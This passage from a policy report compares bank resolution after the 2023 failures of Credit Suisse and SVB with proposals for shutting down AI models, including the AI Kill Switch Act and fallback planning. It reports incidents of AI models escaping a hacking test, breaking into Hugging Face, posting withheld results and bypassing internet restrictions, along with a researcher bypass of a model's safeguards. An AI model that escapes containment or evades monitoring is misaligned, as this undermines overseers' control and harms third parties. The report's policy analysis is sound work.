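FINMA and UBS appealed, and the case was still pending before Switzerland's highest court on 22 October 2026, according to Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni* (2026). The bondholders have had less success abroad. *CS-Übernahme* (Frank, 2026) reports that a New York appeals court rejected a claim against Switzerland. Investors have also sent the Swiss government at least nine notices of dispute under investment treaties, according to IISD's *Switzerland faces ISDS claims over Credit Suisse AT1 bond write-off* (2026).

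The same Swiss court had also ruled against the government's cuts to Credit Suisse managers' bonuses, but the highest court reinstated the cuts in a judgment published in October 2026. The cuts were based on an existing article of the banking law that covered banks receiving state aid. The comparison suggests that settling powers in advance helps, although the government could still win the bond appeal. A resolution would also have removed the bondholders' main grievance, because the shareholders would have received nothing.

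Switzerland has started to revise its rules. JURIST reports that in October 2025 the government published legislation to define FINMA's powers over a bank that is no longer viable and to rank AT1 holders ahead of shareholders. The government and UBS still disagree about how much capital UBS should hold, according to Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse Bankers Lose Final Bid to Win Back Bonuses*. These rules matter more than they did before 2023 because UBS has absorbed the only Swiss rival of similar importance, leaving no comparable domestic bank to buy it if it fails.

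### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served technology companies and their investors, had about $209 billion of assets at the end of 2022. It filed its first resolution plan under the FDIC's insured-bank rule that December. SVB said the plan would allow a resolution that "preserves value and minimizes disruption" (quoted in Jeffery Zhang, *Too Scared to Use*, 2026). The FDIC was still reviewing the plan when the bank failed three months later.

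On 8 March 2023 SVB announced that it had sold about $21 billion of securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day and were preparing to withdraw another $100 billion on the morning of 10 March. California's regulator closed the bank that day, before there was time to look for a buyer, and put the FDIC in charge.

The FDIC first followed a standard procedure, moving SVB's insured deposits to a temporary bank and telling other depositors that they would receive part of their money within a week and a certificate for the rest. But over 90% of SVB's deposits were uninsured, and customers of similar banks began to wonder whether their money was safe. On Sunday 12 March, regulators closed Signature Bank as well. The FDIC, the Federal Reserve and the Treasury then used a "systemic risk exception" that allowed the FDIC to protect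 every depositor at both banks. The Federal Reserve also offered other banks loans of up to a year against their government bonds and similar securities. It valued these at face value, although many had fallen in price as interest rates rose.

The FDIC put both banks' businesses into bridge banks under new managers and sold most of the businesses within two weeks. It initially estimated that SVB's failure would cost the deposit insurance fund about $20 billion, and later attributed $14.2 billion of the cost to protecting uninsured deposits. Other banks had to repay that $14.2 billion through a special charge. SVB's shareholders lost their investment, and the FDIC expected its unsecured creditors to recover nothing.

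It is therefore fair to call this a bailout of depositors, but the FDIC also used resolution tools much as intended. Its staff had practised setting up bridge banks, which helped them do it quickly, and SVB's plan had listed the sale as one of the options.

The bank's own preparations were less useful. SVB's plan described how to sell the bank, and the FSB says it gave officials a helpful start in understanding the business. But the failures showed how much a resolution suffers when a bank cannot quickly give buyers information or carry out its plans for keeping key staff. SVB had also not prepared to find cash for long enough to complete a sale. It did not test its ability to borrow from the Federal Reserve in 2022, and it lacked the necessary arrangements when the run began.

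### First Republic

First Republic, a bank for wealthy individuals, lost depositors' confidence after SVB failed but survived for another seven weeks. It had filed its third resolution plan more than four years after its second, at around the same time as SVB filed its first. When First Republic closed on 1 May 2023, the FDIC sold it to JPMorgan Chase, and its offices opened that morning as JPMorgan branches.

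About 68% of First Republic's deposits were uninsured, but the FDIC did not need the systemic risk exception because JPMorgan took over all the deposits. The FDIC estimated that the failure would cost the insurance fund $13 billion. Officials had weeks to arrange a buyer, time they lacked at SVB. But the sale made the largest US bank even larger, which may make the next crisis harder to handle.

None of the three American banks had to issue long-term debt to absorb losses, as the largest US banking groups do. If SVB had owed bondholders another $20 billion that ranked below its deposits, those bondholders could in principle have borne the loss that fell on the insurance fund, and uninsured depositors would have had less reason to run. The FDIC and the Federal Reserve were already working on such a requirement before the failures and proposed one later in 2023.

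Gould sees the two failures as evidence against insured-bank plans, since the insurance fund suffered large losses even though both banks had filed plans. He doubts that anyone had planned for SVB to move from one kind of temporary bank on Friday to a full guarantee on Sunday. He also quotes the FDIC's inspector general, who found in 2024 that the agency's readiness to resolve large regional banks was "not sufficiently mature". The inspector general partly blamed a suspension of plan filings from 2018 to 2021 and a shortage of staff to review them. That finding is at least as much a reason to improve planning as to abolish the plans.

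Gould also cites law professor Michael Ohlrogge's estimate that inefficient resolutions have cost the FDIC an extra $41 billion over fifteen years, and he worries that resolution planning contributed. Planning can't directly explain much of that cost, because most failed banks were far too small to file a plan. It might have distracted FDIC staff from ordinary failures, but Gould offers no evidence that it did.

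### SVB's British subsidiary

SVB UK had assets of about £11.6 billion and provided no critical functions, so the Bank of England had planned to put it into insolvency. On Friday 10 March 2023 customers withdrew about 30% of its deposits in five to six hours. The Bank of England announced that the insolvency would go ahead unless important new information emerged.

The announcement attracted buyers. SVB UK tried to sell itself over the weekend while officials prepared for both an insolvency and a transfer. When that attempt failed, the Bank of England used its resolution powers to sell all of SVB UK's shares to HSBC for £1. It also wrote down capital instruments held by the American parent. Customers had access to their accounts on Monday.

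This was possible because SVB had moved its British business from a branch into a subsidiary in 2022, a change prompted by its growth and the Prudential Regulation Authority's policy. The subsidiary had its own shares, which the Bank of England could transfer even though the FDIC had just taken over the American bank. But SVB UK still relied on its parent's technology, so the Bank of England had to coordinate with the FDIC to keep the subsidiary's systems running.

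The sale depended on finding a buyer able to support the bank. Parliament partly addressed this problem with the Bank Resolution (Recapitalisation) Act 2025, which lets the Bank of England draw on the deposit insurance scheme. That money would help if a buyer wanted the business but not its losses, or if the bank had to be held in a bridge bank before being sold.

### Zhang's argument that officials will not use the regime

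Zhang thinks the events of 2023 exposed two faults in the US regime. It is the wrong tool for a panic, and officials are too afraid to use it even when it is the right one. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Living wills and the FDIC's power to resolve holding companies deal with one firm at a time.
2. In a panic, people doubt many banks at once. Only measures that cover the whole system can reassure them, such as deposit insurance or emergency lending to all banks.
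3. When a bank first gets into trouble, officials often cannot tell whether the problem is confined to that bank.
4. If they use an untested method and it fails, they could cause a recession. Wealthy depositors and investors are meanwhile demanding a rescue.
5. Officials therefore choose guarantees and bailouts that have worked before. The resolution regime remains untested, which makes the next group of officials even less willing to try it.

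SVB fits the first three steps well. Its reliance on uninsured deposits was unusual, but rising interest rates had reduced the value of bonds at every bank. Resolving SVB alone would have left customers of other banks unsure whether theirs would fail next. The deposit guarantee and the Federal Reserve's lending addressed that fear.

Zhang considers Credit Suisse's trouble specific to that bank, the kind of case he says resolution was built for. A year earlier, FINMA had called the bank's emergency plans "effective and ready to implement". If Zhang is right that the problem was isolated, only the authorities' fear of an untested method can explain why they set the plan aside.

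His historical examples are weaker. He presents the 1984 rescue of the bank Continental Illinois as a success for dealing with one firm at a time. But regulators promised to protect all its depositors and creditors, so the case does not show that they can impose losses on creditors without causing a panic. The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management survived in 1998 because fourteen firms invested $3.6 billion in it. Both cases show that a targeted rescue can work, but a resolution regime is supposed to avoid rescues.

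Zhang also overstates how much of the regime was available for SVB. SVB's 2022 plan came under the FDIC's separate rule for insured banks, and its $209 billion of assets put it below the $250 billion threshold that Zhang gives for the Dodd-Frank regime. He suggests that the FDIC could have used its power to resolve holding companies instead, but notes elsewhere that this power excludes insured banks. The FDIC might have applied it to SVB's parent company, but the run was on deposits at the bank.

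The American failures are therefore a poor test of the full regime. Credit Suisse was the only case in which the authorities set aside a mature plan, and the FSB argues that preparation gave them a workable alternative to the sale. This is a fair reply to the claim that planning was useless, but it doesn't fully answer Zhang. A last-resort plan may improve officials' choices in a crisis, but bank investors may still expect them not to use it.

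### Would practice on smaller banks help?

Zhang proposes that Congress extend the Dodd-Frank regime to groups with about $25 billion of assets. The regime would then cover at least 85 bank holding companies, and officials would have more chances to use it when the stakes are lower. He compares this with the Federal Reserve's emergency lending programmes. The Fed took nine months to set up six of them during the 2007–08 crisis, but launched thirteen in two months during the pandemic because it could copy its earlier designs.

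Practice on smaller banks would probably help officials with bridge banks, valuations and decisions under pressure. It would be a less convincing test of the method designed for the largest groups, because a smaller group may have little holding-company debt to absorb losses. A successful resolution of a $25 billion bank would also be weak evidence that markets could tolerate a bail-in of a bank like Credit Suisse. Zhang recognises part of this problem and warns that investors would ignore practice on very small banks. The FDIC's 2026 proposal would move US policy the other way.

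Zhang is also sceptical that writing plans improves how banks are run. According to a government audit he cites, a bank spent between 55,000 and about a million working hours a year on its plan in the early years, at a cost of $500,000 to $105 million a year. He expects later plans to require much less effort, so he thinks they put little pressure on banks to become simpler. He also doubts that regulators can credibly reject a plan after ignoring plans in a real crisis.

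Citigroup's experience counts against Zhang's criticism. More than ten years after the first living wills, officials found that its forecasting could not handle a changed scenario, and the bank built a new system in response. But a test revealed the problem, so the criticism may still apply to plans that banks merely update and refile.

### Do investors now expect to bear losses?

If investors expect a bailout, they lend to large banks too cheaply and give too little attention to risk. The FSB's 2021 evaluation of the too-big-to-fail reforms found that measures of this problem had improved. But it was published before Credit Suisse failed, so it could not cover how investors reacted when the authorities set aside the bank's resolution plan.

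For its later review, the FSB interviewed representatives of 13 large global investors in July 2023. They said the market had mostly expected Credit Suisse to enter resolution and its bondholders to bear losses in the usual order. The sample was small, and the investors were recalling these expectations four months later, knowing how the crisis had ended.

Prices are less affected by hindsight. Credit Suisse's AT1 bonds traded at less than a third of their face value on the last trading day before the rescue, so buyers clearly saw a high risk of loss. But these are among the riskiest bonds a bank issues, so their price is weak evidence of what holders of ordinary bail-in debt expected. SVB's uninsured depositors were not confident of a rescue either, or they would have had less reason to withdraw $40 billion in a day.

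The outcomes in 2023 may have weakened investors' expectations of losses in future bank failures. Holders of more than CHF 50 billion of Credit Suisse's bail-in bonds avoided the conversion that FINMA had prepared, and every uninsured depositor at the three American banks got their money back.

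## What must AI developers be able to shut down today?

No US federal law requires AI developers to keep the ability to shut down the models they have released. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would create that duty. Existing state and EU laws deal mainly with safety plans and incident reports, although the EU can also have a model withdrawn. Developers have made some voluntary promises, and in 2026 two interrupted their own models or training.

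### Four meanings of "shutdown"

People use "shutdown" for four different events. Suppose an insurer uses version 3 of a model to read medical claims while the developer trains version 4.

| Event | What the developer does | What happens to the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping a model's use | Stops running version 3 or blocks access to it | Its claims system stops at once |
| Stopping a training run | Halts the computing that is producing version 4 | Nothing, although version 4 may arrive late |
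| Withdrawing a version | Retires version 3 and offers another | It must test the other version and move to it |
| Winding up the developer | Closes the company or sells its business | Nothing at first, if someone keeps paying for the computers and staff |

Bank resolution deals with the last of these events, in which the firm has failed but its services should continue. A dangerous model presents almost the opposite problem, because the service may have to stop while the company is healthy. Preparing for one event may therefore do little for another. For example, a contract that let the insurer run version 3 on its own computers would be valuable if the developer went bankrupt, but useless if version 3 itself were unsafe.

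### Who would the AI Kill Switch Act cover?

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. Under the text that Lieu published, U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a company would have to meet three conditions to be covered:

- It operates a covered AI system, or a system that incorporates one.
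- It offers the technology to others through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar.
- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year.

An AI system is covered if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices, even if the developer spent less by using its own computers. The first condition could also cover a software company that builds its product on another firm's model. That company could cut off its own customers, but it could not stop the model from running elsewhere.

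The revenue test only roughly identifies the models whose loss would be most disruptive. It would miss a model that many people used for free. It also looks back a year, so a new developer whose first model became popular in January would stay outside the rules until the following January. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update the definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, and could use those updates to close some of these gaps.

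### What would a company have to be able to do?

The secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the part of the department that protects critical computer systems. Within 90 days of enactment, the secretary would have to issue rules requiring each covered company to maintain the technical ability to do four things:

1. Stop inference, which means running the model to respond to requests.
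2. End users' access to it.
3. Suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that the company or the secretary identifies as a risk.
4. Shut the system down.

The bill does not define "shut down", so it is unclear what the fourth ability adds to the first two. It might include turning off the software around a model, such as agents (programs that use the model to carry out tasks by themselves). The list does not include stopping a training run.

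An earlier California bill, SB 1047, did include training. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of the training run and of any copies and modified versions under their control. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

The federal bill also lists milder measures, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving operations that depend on it to a backup system or an earlier version. But the secretary would only have to *consider* requiring these measures when writing the rules. The secretary would also have to consider, but not address, the risk that a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Rules that require no backups could therefore still comply with the law.

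The agency would have up to 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting down a model, but the binding rules would be due after 90. Companies might therefore have to build their shutdown systems before the standards are published.

### When could the government order a shutdown?

The secretary could give an emergency order only after determining, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill defines four kinds:

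- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- loss of control, meaning that the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions without permission.

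Only the second kind has a minimum level of harm, so what counts as one of the others is very open to dispute. None of them counts if it happens during structured testing. A company would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, which is a long time when a system can act within minutes.

The press release *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a power to shut down a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". This makes the power sound preventive, but under the bill's text a credible risk is not enough for an order. Credible risk appears only in the list of graduated measures that the secretary must consider when writing the rules. Bank authorities, by contrast, can order changes while a bank is still healthy.

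The order must be proportionate to the incident. As soon as practicable, the company would have to preserve the model's weights, tell users about the order and how it might affect them, and confirm to the department that it had complied. Preserving the weights, the numbers set during training that make the model work, would allow investigators to study the model and the company to restart it later. The department would then verify compliance through an audit, an inspection or another kind of review.

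Users might therefore first hear of a shutdown after the government had ordered it. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the bill raises concerns about business continuity. The bill would not require a developer to find out which customers depend most on a model or how long they could manage without it. No authority would have to assess in advance whether a shutdown would be tolerable.

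This is the largest difference from bank resolvability. A company could have a working shutdown switch that officials were afraid to use because they did not know what else would stop. Fear of the wider effects was one reason the Swiss authorities did not use the bail-in they had prepared for Credit Suisse.

### Appeals, penalties and faulty switches

A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order, and the secretary would have five days to decide. Failure to answer would count as a refusal. The company could also petition a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.

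The order would stay in force while the secretary reconsidered it, whereas a Bank of England direction to a British bank normally has no effect until the appeal is over. The stricter rule makes sense for a model that is causing harm, but a mistaken order could cut off every user for a week before the secretary had to respond.

The department could fine a company up to $2 million a day for breaking the rules and up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. A company with the minimum $500 million of revenue could owe a full year's revenue after defying an order for 25 days. Before imposing a fine, the department would have to give the company notice and the chance of a hearing.

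The bill's exception for technical defects is more worrying. If a defect leads to a violation, the company is not considered in violation as long as it fixes the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This is reasonable for a late form, but the wording also appears to cover a defect in the shutdown mechanism itself. The bill does not explicitly require regular tests, and the 30 days do not begin until someone finds the defect. The department might find it by investigating and demanding documents, but Citigroup's derivatives systems show how long a weakness can last until officials ask for a demonstration. Customers might not learn of it either, because the bill exempts companies' non-public submissions from freedom-of-information laws.

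### Would it have applied to the incidents behind it?

Lieu's office says the bill addresses problems caused by two recent incidents. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test of their hacking abilities and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two new Anthropic models after learning that someone had found a way around the safeguards on one of them.

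The emergency power probably would not have covered either case. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face breach began inside a structured test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The department could argue that the models had left the test once they attacked another company. OpenAI could reply that the incident was still part of the test, and that the bill covers only technology offered to third parties.

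The Anthropic case fits even less well. Officials were responding to a newly discovered weakness, and none of the accounts describes ten deaths, $100 million of damage or a model escaping control. If the accounts are complete, the secretary would have had no covered incident to base an order on.

### The bill's status and its rival

The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027. If it does not, he would have to reintroduce it, probably in better political conditions. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that House Democrats have elected him to their fourth-highest post and that the party won majorities in both chambers in November.

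Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced a rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, on the same day as Lieu's. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The Secretary could use this power before any harm occurred, and "development" could include a training run. The two bills therefore complement each other to some extent. But stopping development would do little for people who already depended on a released model.

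As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have replaced state laws on frontier models, the largest and most capable ones. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill to let stricter state laws stand, and may go ahead without Obernolte.

### Existing state and European laws

California's SB 53, which took effect in 2026, requires large developers to publish frameworks that explain, among other things, how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, according to Inc. Russia. Illinois also has a frontier safety law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) lists it with the California and New York laws that the original FRONTIER Act would have brought under federal control.

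SB 53 lets developers choose how to respond. If a developer states in its published framework that it would take a model offline, it has to follow that framework. The law does not require it to build a shutdown mechanism or show that one works.

The EU's AI Act comes closer to letting a regulator withdraw a model. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must carry out adversarial testing, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity, according to AI Governance Handbook's *Frontier Models*. A model falls into this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations or if the EU's AI Office designates it. Under Article 93 of the Act, the European Commission may ask a developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, and can fine a developer that refuses.

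The Act has a separate rule for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, but it does not apply yet. When it does, the people overseeing these systems will have to be able to halt them "in a safe state" with a stop button or similar procedure. This requirement is closer to bank resolvability than anything in the American bill because it covers the condition in which a shutdown leaves things. But it concerns one system in one use. A model that serves thousands of customers could stop safely at each of them and still cause serious disruption if it stopped for all of them at once.

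### What have developers promised?

Twelve companies had published safety policies for their most advanced models by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. One common element METR describes is a commitment to stop deploying a model if it develops dangerous capabilities before the company has suitable protections. This commitment is mostly about whether to release a model, and customers can learn little from it about what would happen if the company had to withdraw one they already used.

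Companies can also change these promises. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) cites the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) in reporting that the largest developers have weakened key commitments. Anthropic came first in that index with only a C+. In February 2026, it had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. It would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

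A developer that promises to stop also needs a procedure for stopping. In 2026, Guidelight AI Standards, a nonprofit that writes standards for controlling AI, searched the public documents of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI for containment plans. These plans specify in advance which permissions the company would revoke if a model tried to evade control, who could keep working with the model, and when it would go fully offline.

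Guidelight found few protocols that were ready for an emergency, according to Assodigitale's *Studio* (2026). OpenAI scored highest, with 3 out of 5, because it had several times suspended its own work after safety incidents. It had also described its conditions for restarting, but it had no formal public plan for future incidents. Anthropic and Meta came last.

These scores are based on public evidence, and a company may have a good plan that it keeps private. OpenAI told TechCrunch that it has a process for restricting a model's permissions, suspending its work or taking it fully offline, and that it has used this process. Google said that the review did not reflect all its safety measures, but did not answer when asked whether it had an undisclosed plan. Meta would not say whether it had one, Inc. Russia reports.

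Companies may have a legal reason for this silence. Lily Li, a privacy and AI lawyer, told reporters that a company could face false advertising claims if it made a very specific public commitment and failed to keep it. Bank authorities avoid some of this problem by reading the detailed plans in private and publishing only their findings. No comparable body reads AI companies' containment plans, so outsiders must rely on what the companies choose to publish.

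Even a good containment plan would cover only part of a shutdown. Guidelight reportedly assessed practices including monitoring a company's own systems, suspending work after repeated warnings, and using independent checks. These practices help a company control its model, but they would not show whether a hospital or a bank could manage without it.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI interrupted its work several times in the summer and autumn of 2026. In July it disclosed that it had pulled back a model because of safety concerns. The model had ignored an instruction to keep its test results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted them publicly, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. The model had not been released to the public, so no customer lost a service.

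After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI put a two-week pause on some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). It also kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August.

The September pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to summer incidents in which agents had probed US government websites.

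Read literally, the statement could cover customers' use of these models with tools such as web browsers. But press reports described it as a pause in training and did not identify any group of customers who had lost access. OpenAI gave no end date and said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

These pauses are good evidence that a developer can stop its own training and testing, even when the delay is expensive. They are much weaker evidence that it can withdraw a service, because the company that decided to pause bore most of the cost itself.

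### Anthropic's suspended models

Anthropic's customers lost a service in June 2026. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around the safeguards on Fable 5, a new general-purpose model. The bypass let the model find security flaws in software and show how to exploit them. When the Commerce Department learned of this, it placed export controls on Fable 5 and another new model, Mythos 5. PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* dates the controls to 12 June.

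The controls restricted access only for foreign nationals. But Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*. The department lifted the controls later that month, and Anthropic made the models available again after an interruption of less than three weeks.

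Roll Call does not report how many people lost access or what they used instead. The controls named only these two models, so customers could presumably return to Anthropic's earlier ones. Because both models were new, few businesses would have had time to build important operations around them. Withdrawing a model that companies had relied on for two years could be much more disruptive, and the June suspension is little evidence of how disruptive.

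A missing capability can turn a limited order into a complete shutdown. Anthropic could not separate American users from everyone else quickly enough, so they lost access even though the government had not restricted it for them. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to suspend particular users, but that ability alone would not have solved Anthropic's problem. The company also needed to know which users the order covered, and would have had to collect and check that information before the order arrived.

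## Which bank requirements could make an AI shutdown feasible?

The operational requirements would probably help most, because they deal with the harm that a shutdown could do to hospitals, banks and other customers. These customers need a fallback, such as an earlier model, another supplier's model or a procedure without AI. Requirements on legal entities and funding deal with other questions, such as who has the authority to stop a model and whether the company can afford to stop it.

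| Bank requirement | Obstacle to an AI shutdown | Possible AI counterpart | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational continuity | Some customers would lose a service they cannot do without | A register of critical uses, a longest tolerable outage for each, and tested fallbacks | Computing capacity kept ready |
| Separate legal entities | One company does everything, so its insolvency could disrupt everything | A protected unit that serves critical customers, holds the model's weights and can order a stop | Duplicate staff and systems |
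| Loss-absorbing capacity and cash | Revenue falls while the bills continue | A cash reserve, or a bond that the developer forfeits if it fails to act | Money it cannot use elsewhere |

### Which uses are critical?

A bank can identify its critical services from its own records, but an AI developer may not know what people use its model for. A request to summarise a patient's notes looks much like a request to summarise a novel. A hospital may also have bought its software from another company that pays the developer for access to the model, so the developer has never dealt with the hospital.

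Customers are better placed to find out what a shutdown would affect. After the US government's order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, Gartner, a technology consultancy, advised companies to list every process the suspension affected. It also advised them to rank each process by its importance to the business, how independently the AI acts, whether the AI's actions can be reversed, and how much the process depends on the particular model.

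Such a list protects one company. The bank rules suggest a further step, in which the developer collects this information from its customers and an authority checks it. For each critical use, the register would give the longest outage that users could tolerate and the fallback that would take over. Some invented entries show how much these could differ:

| Use | Longest tolerable outage | Fallback |
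|---|---|---|
| Screening card payments for fraud | One minute | An earlier model that is already running, then fixed rules |
| Checking drug doses in a hospital | 15 minutes | A pharmacist |
| Reading medical insurance claims | Three days | Another supplier's model, or a queue |
| Drafting advertisements | A month | None |

The hospital's entry is credible only if enough pharmacists are on duty. If the hospital cut their number after buying the software, the fallback would not work in practice.

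Customers might also exaggerate how critical their uses are. If a place on the register is free and brings priority in an emergency, a marketing company has a reason to call its advertisements critical. To discourage this, the developer could charge for reserved capacity, or customers could be required to take part in tests. Sector regulators, such as those for hospitals or banks, could check the claims.

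*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a related register. A public authority would keep a library of emergency scenarios. AI developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan in advance, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had committed. The authority would then look for gaps and conflicts between the plans.

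This register would record planned responses rather than every critical use, but it could reveal conflicts between plans that no single company can see. For instance, a developer might plan to send its customers to a rival that plans to stop accepting new customers in an emergency. Mengesha would allow wide access to the scenarios but restrict access to the plans. A list of critical uses would need at least as much protection, because an attacker could use it to choose which services to disrupt.

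### Safe fallback

Under an informal proposal called safe fallback, regulators would require companies that provide AI services to build and test a way of moving customers temporarily to a weaker but more trustworthy system. Hospitals' duty to have backup power is a precedent. The case for making this compulsory is that a developer and its customers keep most of the profit from running a model, while the rest of society would bear most of the harm from a catastrophe, so developers are likely to spend too little on making a shutdown bearable.

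Suppose a company uses a model to watch its network for attacks, and the developer receives credible reports that copies of the model are working together to launch one. Under the proposal, the response would go roughly like this:

1. The developer warns every customer that uses the model for security.
2. It sends their requests to the previous model, and rewrites the accompanying instructions to suit that model.
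3. It watches more strictly for attempts to bypass the safeguards, while the customer brings in human experts to support the weaker model.
4. If the threat requires it, the developer moves other customers too.
5. It brings back the newer model once it has understood and fixed the fault.

The developer and its customers would decide on these steps and rehearse them beforehand.

The proposal leaves several questions open. If developers doubt several generations of models, the last one they trust may be too weak to help much, and a specialised system or a non-AI procedure might work better. The fallback may also have the same flaw as the model it replaces. The fallback may need separate computers, and the developer may have to hide its details from a model that could try to interfere. Someone must also decide when the threat is over. If only law-abiding companies pay for fallbacks, the requirement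 could slow the most careful developers.

### What the June suspension showed about fallbacks

Anthropic received the government's order at 5:21 pm on 12 June and had to comply at once, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order did not affect its other models. am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* reported that new sessions in Anthropic's own products moved to the user's default model or to Opus 4.8, an earlier model. Sessions already running on Fable 5 ended with an error, and requests from other companies' software failed until those companies chose another model.

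The automatic fallback therefore worked for people who opened a new chat, but not for businesses that had built Fable 5 into their systems, which are more likely to have critical uses. Gartner advised companies not to rely on the fallback and to pause any use that could not tolerate lower quality or changes in safety behaviour or tool use.

Forrester's *Total Recall* considers substantial harm to businesses unlikely, because they lost Fable 5 only three days after its release.

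Even so, the case suggests two weaknesses in using an earlier model as the fallback. The first is that the earlier model may no longer be available. On 15 June, with Fable 5 still suspended, Anthropic retired two older models, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. Requests to them then returned errors instead of passing to another model, according to Claude Marketplaces (2026). The main fallback, Opus 4.8, was still available, but a customer that had chosen Opus 4 as its backup would have lost it in the same week. A fallback requirement would need to specify how long a developer must keep an earlier model working.

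An earlier model may also share the fault. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes tests of other models on the security flaws that Amazon's researchers had found with Fable 5. Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws, as could OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and another company's Kimi K2.7. Every model tested could also reproduce the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw.

Anthropic gave this as evidence that the bypass had not exposed any unusual danger. If its tests were sound, the suspension did little to remove this ability from the market. Moving everyone to Opus 4.8 would not have helped even if the ability had been dangerous.

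Since access returned on 1 July, Anthropic has used a fallback in daily operation. An improved classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, blocks the reported bypass in over 99% of cases. It sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8 and tells the user. Anthropic accepts that the classifier also catches more harmless coding requests. Daily use is in one way a better test than a yearly rehearsal, because a switching fault would show up quickly. But the fallback handles only some requests, so its use does not show that Opus 4.8 could take over all of them at once.

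### How much computing would a fallback need?

Suppose a developer's newest model answers 1,000,000 requests an hour on 10,000 chips, and 15% of the requests are critical. An earlier, smaller model can answer 200 requests per chip each hour, twice as many as the newest one. The earlier model could then handle the 150,000 critical requests each hour on 750 chips.

The developer might not have to buy extra chips, because the shutdown would free the 10,000 that ran the newest model, and the earlier model could serve every customer on 5,000 of them. But loading and checking a model on thousands of chips takes time. If this took two hours and a third of the critical requests could not wait that long, 250 chips would already have to be running the earlier model. If investigators suspected tampering and had to isolate the original chips, all 750 chips needed for critical requests would have to be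 somewhere else.

At an invented price of $3 per chip per hour, 750 chips would cost about $20 million a year. The developer could recover part of this cost by using the chips for interruptible research. However, 750 chips might not be enough. If the earlier model needed two attempts at a task that the newest one completed in one, the critical requests would need 1,500 chips.

Now suppose the earlier model has the same fault and the developer must switch off both. The developer has 40% of the market, and its two rivals have 35% and 25%. Each rival can handle 10% more requests than it does now, so together they can absorb 3.5 plus 2.5, or 6, of the 40 percentage points lost. That is 150,000 requests an hour, which equals the number of critical requests in this example.

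The rivals could therefore serve every critical user if they turned away everyone else who came to them. If they instead took requests in the order they arrived, critical users would get only about 15% of the places.

| Situation | Critical requests that need a fallback each hour | Critical requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier model on 750 chips | 150,000 | 150,000 |
| Rivals serve critical requests first | 150,000 | 150,000 |
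| Rivals serve requests as they arrive | 150,000 | 22,500 |
| The larger rival has the same fault, and the smaller one serves critical requests first | 281,250 | 62,500 |

A register would account for the difference between the second and third rows, with no extra chips. The last row assumes that 15% of the larger rival's requests are critical too. This case is the hardest to prepare for because the fault removes much of the spare capacity and increases the number of customers who need it. The smaller rival might rent some of the idle chips, but it would have to be willing to run its own model on them.

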